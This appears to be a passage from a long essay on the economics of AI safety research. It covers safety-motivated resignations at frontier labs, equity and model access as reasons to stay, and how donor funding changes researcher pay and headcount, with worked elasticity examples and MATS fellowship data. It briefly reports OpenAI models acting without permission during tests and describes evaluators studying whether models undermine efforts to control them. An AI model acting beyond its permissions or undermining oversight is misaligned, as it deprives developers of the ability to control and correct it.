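Coxon's resignation was also a way of speaking out. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that his posts drew 169 million views within days, 28 times as many as Leike's. Amodei replied that he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed, and set out a plan for slowing AI development while continuing to build. The plan included giving independent evaluators access similar to employees'. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes Altman's promise that OpenAI would do the same.

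It is hard to know how much Coxon's resignation contributed to these promises. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs had signed a letter calling for ways to slow the pace of automated AI development, and in August OpenAI had stopped training its latest models for two weeks. Signing the letter was safer than criticizing an employer, because it called for government action and Amodei himself signed it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should regulate itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow.

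### David Robinson leaves OpenAI

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI and wrote the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In October 2026 he explained his resignation in The Atlantic. He respected his former colleagues but thought the company was moving too quickly between launches to take enough care.

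According to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), Robinson argued that OpenAI had succeeded by trial and error, releasing products and fixing problems as they appeared, but that this had become too dangerous as AI grew more capable. He pointed to OpenAI's failure to stop its models from acting without permission during tests. He wanted labs to learn from nuclear power plants, which use slow planning and layers of backup so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

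He was objecting to a method OpenAI had used for years. If staff think more powerful technology calls for more caution, an employer can therefore lose their confidence without changing anything. A written promise to keep the original mission would not have prevented this. Robinson thought new rules alone would not be enough either, because the problem was the company's culture.

OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving its monitoring of models in use, and making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. Constantin reports that it had just shelved the launch of a model that failed its safety tests, which is some evidence for that last claim. Robinson had left the week before his essay appeared. After three and a half years he had probably received many of his shares,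 so his resignation is weaker evidence of financial sacrifice than Coxon's.

### The same belief, two decisions

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger but stayed at the company. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes his view that Anthropic "is trying its best" but does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He considered the risk from current models low.

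Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, also supported much of what Coxon wrote. Writing in a personal capacity, Marks said that developers continue partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believe they are racing less responsible rivals. He added that senior employees tend to be the most worried.

The case for staying assumes that competing companies would build dangerous AI anyway. If so, a careful lab at the frontier might find better safety methods and have more influence over the rules. Safety researchers inside it can study the newest models and object to bad decisions before the lab carries them out. By resigning, they would lose these opportunities without stopping the company.

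Coxon accepts that Anthropic's efforts are genuine. He believes that without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown, no company can responsibly build AI that surpasses people. He argues that every lab can use the others to justify continuing, and that pressure to win will eventually lead even a careful lab to skip steps in overseeing its models. He also thinks private companies should not decide alone whether to build such AI. A researcher who leaves stops contributing to the race and can warn the public without an employer's approval.

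Part of the disagreement is about whether a careful company makes its rivals more careful or merely adds to the competition. Staying would look better if Anthropic's example led rivals to adopt better safeguards, and worse if its success mainly made them train stronger models sooner. The promises of outside access in September support the first view a little, since OpenAI followed Anthropic. But both companies were also reportedly working on more powerful models, and OpenAI had begun training one in August.

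The two men's jobs also matter, because a lab loses work on making its models more powerful when a pretraining researcher leaves, and work on making them safe when the head of alignment science leaves. Coxon and Hubinger could therefore have agreed completely about the danger, and about how much money they would give up to reduce it, and still have made different choices.

### What makes it hard to leave

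Unvested equity becomes a stronger reason to stay when a company does well. Suppose a researcher receives shares worth $2.4 million, which vest evenly over four years. After one year, $1.8 million remains unvested. If the share price has tripled by then, she would forfeit shares worth $5.4 million by leaving. She may think the commercial success that raised the price has also distorted the company's mission, so the financial cost of leaving can be highest when she most wants to go.

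Vested shares can make it easier for a researcher to leave, because once she can sell them she may be rich enough to give up her next share grant. A stock market listing could therefore lead some disappointed staff to leave, unless the company attaches conditions to their vested shares.

Access to models is harder to replace with money. An alignment researcher who studies unreleased systems may be unable to run the same experiments at any nonprofit. METR's six places inside Anthropic lessen this loss for a few people, but they are better suited to researchers who want to assess risks than to those who want to train a safer model.

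Colleagues matter too, especially in a small field where few people can give useful advice on a hard problem. Researchers who leave as a group can keep working together, as Anthropic's founders did. Once several members of a team have left, the others have less reason to stay, so a lab that loses a respected team leader may lose more people than you would expect from what it pays.

Some people stay because they think a replacement would care less. How strong this argument is depends on who the replacement would be and what the researcher would do instead. Suppose a researcher does 100 units of useful safety work a year at a lab, and her replacement would do 80. If she leaves, the lab loses only 20 units. If she would do 50 units at an evaluator that could not otherwise fill the post, she does more good by moving. But if the lab would leave her post empty, she does more good by staying.

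Many people do not apply the replacement argument to work they consider wrong. In the second Zurich experiment, honest participants often refused immoral jobs even though refusing changed nothing. Anthropic gave the same argument for dropping its pledge to pause, with rival companies in place of rival applicants. A researcher who rejects it for a company has a reason to question it in her own case, though she may be far easier to replace than a leading lab.

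### Quiet exits and quiet stays

Journalists usually hear about a resignation because the person who resigned wants them to. Suppose 100 researchers leave a lab in a year and ten of them publicly blame its attitude to safety. Safety explains 10% of the departures if none of the other 90 left for the same reason, and half if 40 of them did. It's impossible to tell from the public cases alone which is true, and agreements not to criticise a former employer would keep more of the people who left over safety from saying so.

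Fortune (2026) found at least five prominent resignations over safety or joint statements by staff at frontier labs since 2023, including Coxon's resignation. That is a small number for companies with thousands of employees, but it leaves out dissatisfied employees who don't protest publicly. Outsiders can't tell an unhappy employee who stays for her shares from a colleague who fully supports the company, but the evidence from procurement officers suggests that the unhappy employee may work less well.

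Stated reasons can also be incomplete. A researcher who cites safety as the reason for leaving may also have been tired, passed over for promotion or attracted by another job, and may still sincerely believe that safety was the main reason. A founder of a rival company has an interest in describing the old employer as careless, while the employer has reasons to describe the departure as routine. Outsiders can be unsure what happened even when a departure is involuntary. In one dispute, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers over their handling of sensitive material and not for raising safety concerns, according to Yicai's *OpenAI安全系统团队负责人辞职* (2026).

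A lab could learn more by comparing departures from its alignment and capabilities teams before and after a change in its safety policy, and checking when each person's shares were due to vest. If many alignment researchers left immediately and gave up large unvested share grants, the change probably mattered a great deal to them. If they waited for the next vesting date and then left, the shares had only delayed their departure, and the lab would have had a few months to persuade them to stay.

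## What funders get for their money

A donor who gives safety nonprofits $10 million a year for salaries may get many more researchers, or mostly the same researchers at higher pay. The result depends on how many people are close to indifferent between safety work and their next best job.

### More research or higher wages

Governments face the same problem when they pay for science. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, notes that most research spending goes to salaries and that the number of scientists changes little when pay rises. He compared US federal research spending with scientists' wages in the Current Population Survey, a large household survey, and found that extra spending raised wages significantly.

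Goolsbee's data ran from 1968 to 1994, according to Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999). Spending raised pay for aeronautical, electrical, mechanical and metallurgical engineers, many of whom worked on defence projects. Mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers did little defence work and got no such raise. A general shortage of engineers would probably have raised pay in all these fields, so the contrast supports his explanation.

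Because of the higher wages, Goolsbee thinks conventional estimates of what research spending achieves may be 30–50% too high. If so, a programme that seemed to produce 130–150 units of research would have produced 100. Forbes ASAP claims that most of the money goes to higher salaries, which is stronger than "a significant fraction", the wording in Goolsbee's abstract.

Higher wages also raise costs for employers that get no federal money, so public projects crowd out some private research. Drawing people into alignment would raise AI labs' costs for capabilities staff only slightly, because the safety field is so small, though a donor worried about capabilities might welcome even that. Labs' hiring has a much larger effect on nonprofits' costs.

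*Defensive Hiring and Creative Destruction* (Fernández-Villaverde, Yu and Zanetti, 2025) also finds that researchers respond weakly to higher rewards. It matches American patent applications from 1970 to 2019 with estimates of each patent's value based on stock prices. When the average value of a field's patents rose by 1%, the number of inventors applying for patents in that field rose by 0.14%. The increase was 0.17% up to 1995 and 0.07% after that.

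These figures are not wage elasticities. Companies usually keep much of what a patent earns, so a 1% rise in its value may raise inventors' pay by far less. If pay rose by 0.3%, for example, the same response would imply a supply elasticity of about 0.5.

Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues argue that established firms hire researchers partly to make them too expensive for newcomers. They find that fewer new firms enter industries where established firms spend more on research, especially where the supply of researchers responds little to pay. This is a correlation, and AI labs have many other reasons to pay well. Still, a lab that bid up pay to hold back a rival would also raise costs for safety nonprofits.

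### Ten million dollars for a field of 100

Suppose a field has 100 researchers who each earn $200,000 a year, and donors add $10 million a year for pay. Total pay rises from $20 million to $30 million, or by a factor of 1.5.

If pay rises by a factor of x, the number of researchers rises by a factor of x^e, where e is the supply elasticity. The pay bill therefore grows by a factor of x × x^e, or x^(1+e). If the pay bill grows by 50%, x^(1+e) = 1.5, so x = 1.5^(1/(1+e)).

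With an elasticity of 0.5, x is 1.5^(2/3), or about 1.31. Pay rises to about $262,000, and the number of researchers rises to 100 × 1.31^0.5, or about 114.5. Dividing $10 million by the 14.5 extra researchers gives roughly $690,000 each. With an elasticity of 2, x is 1.5^(1/3), or about 1.145. Pay rises to about $229,000, and the number of researchers rises to 100 × 1.145², or about 131. Each of the 31 extra researchers costs roughly $320,000.

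| Supply elasticity | New pay | Researchers | Cost per added researcher | Raises for the original 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | $285,000 | 105 | $1.96 million | $8.5 million |
| 0.5 | $262,000 | 114 | $690,000 | $6.2 million |
| 2 | $229,000 | 131 | $320,000 | $2.9 million |

The supply of AI safety researchers may respond more to pay than the supply of scientists in general. Training a new physicist takes many years, but many people on capabilities teams already have the skills for alignment research. If 10,000 people had those skills and 1% moved to safety, a field of 600 would grow by a sixth. But few people who earn $1 million at a lab would move because safety pay had risen from $200,000 to $260,000.

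A nonprofit can also mistake its own success for the field's. If it spends $10 million to hire 25 new researchers, each one costs $400,000. But if 15 of them came from other safety groups that can't replace them, the field has gained only 10 people, at $1 million each.

### Paying scientists to change subject

Some funders try to change what researchers work on without changing where they work. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, measured what this costs at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research. The NIH sometimes invites applications on a chosen topic. Myers examined how scientists' decisions to apply depended on the money available and on how similar the topic was to their earlier work.

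Larger budgets attracted more applicants, but similarity had a much larger effect. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top percentile of similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

The abstract of an earlier draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimates that changing a scientist's direction by one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference", takes four times the funding, or an extra $1 million a year. This implies a starting level of about $330,000 a year. The published abstract gives no such figure but still describes the costs of switching as large.

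Funders may need to pay AI researchers less than biologists to change subject. A biologist might need new equipment and years of reading, while someone who trains language models could use much of the same software to study how to oversee them. Even so, Myers's findings suggest that a funder would get more applicants by asking for work close to what machine-learning researchers already do. But some applicants might relabel projects they had already planned, and the funding may have the least effect on the work of those who are cheapest to attract.

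Myers finds that targeted grants also attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost. A funder who counted only the people who changed subject would miss this benefit.

Academic grants also avoid much of the competition with lab pay, because a professor can take one without giving up her job. They are a poor substitute for salary, since the median American professor would give up only ten cents of pay for a dollar of research funding. Few professors who accept a safety grant are likely to leave for a capabilities team soon afterwards, but their doctoral students are more mobile. If a grant trains three students and one later joins a lab's pretraining team, the funder has also helped pay to train a member of that team.

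The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project gives researchers outside the institute grants and computing time. To judge what such a programme adds, its operators could ask applicants what they will work on if they don't get a grant, then check what the unsuccessful ones did. They could also follow each project's students and postdocs for several years, because those are the people labs are most likely to hire.

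### What computing time buys

Money for computing largely avoids the problem Goolsbee describes. The safety field uses a tiny share of the world's AI chips, so buying more computing time for it doesn't noticeably raise the price. In the example above, $10 million would buy $100,000 of computing for each of the 100 researchers.

Spending the money on computing would add no researchers directly, but it could make the existing ones more productive. If supply elasticity is 0.5, spending it on salaries would increase the number of researchers by about 14.5%. Computing would be better if it raised each person's output by more than that. It probably would for someone who waits days to run an experiment, but not for a theorist.

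More computing power could also make a safety job more attractive to people who would otherwise go to a lab for its resources. But it can't replace access to a lab's unreleased models, which outsiders can't rent.

### Fellowships and the people they add

Training programmes can increase the number of people able to do safety research at any given salary. In Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues' model, supply becomes more elastic when researchers can change fields more easily, and they suggest measures such as affordable online courses. Fellowships go further by paying people while they learn.

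The best-documented example is MATS, a research fellowship in AI safety. Its summer 2026 programme lasted 12 weeks and offered a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, along with housing, meals and travel, according to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*. For the autumn, MATS offered $5,000 a month and raised the computing budget to $8,000 a month, according to *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*. It also began running three fellowships a year.

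The MATS summer stipend works out at $1,250 a week, about a third of what Anthropic pays its own fellows, although MATS also covers housing and meals. Someone who earns $600,000 a year would give up about $138,000 to attend for 12 weeks. A student who would otherwise be a summer intern gives up much less, so the programme is more likely to change her plans. Early training also makes sense given Myers's findings, because students have less past work to abandon.

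MATS had trained 446 fellows by the time it advertised the summer programme. It reported that about 80% of alumni worked directly in AI safety or security and about 10% had co-founded AI safety start-ups. Those start-ups include Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models.

The reported share of alumni working on AI safety depends partly on who answers the surveys. In the *MATS alumni impact analysis*, 78% of respondents from the first four programmes were working on alignment or control, as employees, interns or independent researchers. But only 72 people, 46% of those alumni, responded. If none of the others did such work, the true share would be about 36%. That is surely too low, but people who have left the field have less reason to answer.

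There is a small sign of this among the people who went into capabilities work. Two of the three the post lists had missed the original survey and answered only in September 2024. An earlier version of the post listed five, but MATS removed two who had not completed the programme in the period it was studying. The three known cases are about 2% of roughly 157 alumni. If a tenth of the 85 alumni who missed the original survey had gone into capabilities work, the true share would be about 6%.

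A later survey, which drew 123 responses in the third quarter of 2025, has similar problems. *Where do MATS alumni go?* warns that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to take part, and that alumni's opinions of how much MATS helped them are not a controlled estimate of its effect.

*MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports weaker results for a single group, those who stayed for additional research. Within five months, 61% were working full-time on AI safety, but many of the group were doing so as independent researchers or doctoral students. Only 6% were at technical safety organisations, and 17% had not found a job. Most of the group had hoped to join a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned this and succeeded. The percentages would fit a group of only 18 people, so another cohort's could be very different. Still, they suggest that a shortage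 of posts, rather than unwillingness to accept nonprofit pay, held some graduates back.

None of these figures shows what the fellows would have done without MATS. Suppose a programme spends $50,000 on each of 100 fellows, and 80 of them go into safety research. If 60 of those 80 would have done so anyway, the programme has added 20 researchers at $250,000 each, but if 75 would have, it has added only five, at $1 million each. These are one-off costs and don't include the researchers' later salaries.

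Even so, training can make money for salaries go further. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, donors could spend $2 million of their $10 million on training that adds 20 willing researchers, and the remaining $8 million on pay. The field would then have about 126 researchers instead of 114. If the training added only five people, the total would still be about 116. The results would be better still in later years, because most of the trained researchers would remain in the field.

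MATS could measure its effect more directly by choosing at random among applicants near the cutoff. It reviewed applications centrally for the first time in summer 2026, so it could rank everyone on the same scale. Comparing the jobs that the randomly accepted and rejected applicants held three years later would show how many people the programme had brought into safety research, and how many into capabilities work.

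A lab's own fellows programme needs the same comparison, but its results are harder to interpret. The lab gets to assess possible recruits, and some fellows might have joined a nonprofit if they had trained elsewhere. A donor would want to know which teams the fellows joined, as well as how many the lab hired.

### Longer grants and more freedom

Funders can also offer researchers more security. MIT Technology Review's *Measure for Measure* (2010) describes how the economist Pierre Azoulay and two colleagues compared scientists who had either Howard Hughes Medical Institute funding or NIH grants between 1998 and 2006. The institute encouraged its scientists to take risks and supported them for five years, with a two-year grace period if it ended their funding. Its scientists were more likely to produce breakthroughs. Some of the difference may come from which scientists the institute chose,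 and the comparison doesn't show whether the longer support or the freedom to take risks mattered more.

Short grants can disrupt even successful laboratories. In *Science, Interrupted*, Tham (2020) studied NIH-funded labs whose renewals arrived late. In the two years around the delay, these labs cut monthly spending by more than 20% on average and by over 90% at the lowest point. Most of the cuts were to employee pay, although labs with other grants could cut less. A safety nonprofit that stopped paying researchers for three months might never get them back, because AI labs could hire them in the meantime.

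The risk of losing a grant works like a pay cut for a researcher. Suppose she earns $400,000 at a nonprofit whose grant has a 25% chance of ending each year, and she would need six months to find another job if it did. Her expected loss is a quarter of $200,000, or $50,000 a year. A funder could remove this risk at the same expected cost by promising six months' pay after any cancellation. If she dislikes risk, the promise is worth more to her than a $50,000 raise, and the funder would also get six more months of work after a cancellation.

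Longer commitments make it harder for a funder to stop paying for poor work. A long final period of funding, like the Howard Hughes grace period, is a reasonable compromise because the funder can still end the grant while giving staff time to plan.

A funder gives up the least when it lets people who already care about safety choose their own problems. They are unlikely to drift far from the subject, and the funder doesn't have to pay them to change direction. The same freedom might persuade a capabilities researcher to take a grant and then carry on with her old work.

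### Access to models without a lab job

The access that Anthropic and OpenAI began giving outside assessors in late 2026 could make nonprofit jobs more attractive without safety funders having to raise salaries.

Anthropic is hosting METR's team of six and working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It has also held early talks with Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, argues that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

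OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, whose terms differ. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research says six of its people will work inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether the company's models try to undermine efforts to control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and can set its own priorities within that run.

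The fourth assessor, Goodfire, studies the internal workings of models and will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that Goodfire turned down a possible purchase by OpenAI for more than $5 billion because it thought it could be more valuable without the sale. That could mean more useful to the world or worth more money, so the refusal is weak evidence that Goodfire's owners gave anything up.

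The METR team at Anthropic and the Apollo team at OpenAI have 12 people between them, about 2% of the people estimated to work in technical safety in 2025. The OpenAI visits are also too short for someone choosing a job for the next five years to rely on, whether they give six weeks of access or four months, which is still only 7% of that time.

Assessors also give up some freedom to publish. According to Apollo's explanation of its terms, quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove information because it is confidential, but not merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. It can, however, tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something, and how removals affect its conclusions. OpenAI's terms also include cool-off periods, and any limit on an assessor's next job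 would be a further drawback for her.

The chair of a British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic to explain its redactions to METR's October assessment. In reply, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in Britain and Ireland, declined to provide the full report. White accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

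A nonprofit could save a lot on pay by offering access to a lab's unreleased models, if its researchers value that access highly. If six researchers would each want an extra $150,000 a year to do the same job without it, access saves their employer $900,000 a year. The employer would lose that saving if the lab ended the arrangement, so it might hesitate to criticise the lab. Anthropic requires its evaluators to be financially and operationally independent, but an evaluator that recruits people by promising them access still depends on the company that provides it. Long notice periods or agreements with several labs would reduce this risk.

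### Should nonprofits match lab salaries?

Nonprofits that compete directly with labs for staff have a good reason to pay more. An evaluator whose staff can't follow a lab's technical arguments may miss a serious flaw in them. Higher pay would also keep experienced people who have children or debts and can't accept a large pay cut indefinitely. The evidence from Mexico and Zambia suggests that it need not drive away committed people.

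The main objection to matching lab pay is cost. A nonprofit with 50 researchers paid $400,000 each spends $20 million a year on their pay. Matching a typical lab package of $1 million would raise this to $50 million before the nonprofit hired anyone new. If the higher pay let it grow to 60 researchers, each of the ten extra people would cost $4 million a year. The cost per researcher is lower if ten of the original staff would otherwise have left. The nonprofit would then have 60 researchers for $60 million instead of 40 for $16 million, which is $2.2 million a year for each researcher gained or kept.

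Raising pay only for those about to leave would be much cheaper. If ten researchers had lab offers but would stay for $750,000, the nonprofit could keep them all for an extra $3.5 million a year, or $350,000 each. Their 40 colleagues might reasonably object. The most committed researchers would earn the least, because they had never asked a lab for an offer. Others would start applying to labs to get a raise, and some would accept the offers they received. If the nonprofit restored equal pay by raising everyone to $750,000, the extra cost would be $17.5 million a year, or $1.75 million for each person kept.

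A published pay scale with higher rates for scarce skills, such as experience training very large models, would be easier to defend. It would still pay some people more than they need, but it would not reward anyone for threatening to leave, and staff could see in advance which skills would earn them more. Nonprofits would also have to decide whether to raise pay for managers and administrators, whose outside offers have risen much less than researchers'.

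Matching can also be self-defeating if every safety group does it, because each might have to pay more just to keep its existing staff, as in the example with a low supply elasticity. Donors who fund several groups can notice this more easily than the groups can, because they can see whether a new recruit came from a lab or from another group they support.

A donor who earns $150,000 and gives away a tenth of it may not want to fund a researcher who earns $1 million, even if hiring her is the best use of the money. Donors who hold shares in AI labs are less likely to find such salaries shocking, and their wealth tends to rise when lab pay does.

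Suppose a donor has $10 million in lab shares, and the lab pays each researcher $400,000 in salary and $600,000 in shares a year. At that rate, the donor could fund ten researchers for a year. If the share price doubles, each researcher's pay rises to $1.6 million, but the donor's shares are worth $20 million and can fund 12.5 researchers. If the price halves, pay falls to $700,000 and the donor can fund only about seven. Donations from shareholders therefore give nonprofits some protection when a boom makes researchers more expensive.

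Donors who work at frontier labs gain financially when the labs do well, which could make them reluctant to fund a group that might delay a lab's next product. Accepting their money could also damage the credibility of an evaluator that judges their company, though it would pose little risk to a nonprofit that trains researchers. METR refuses donations from frontier lab employees, so when rising share prices push up lab pay, it must fund higher salaries from other sources.
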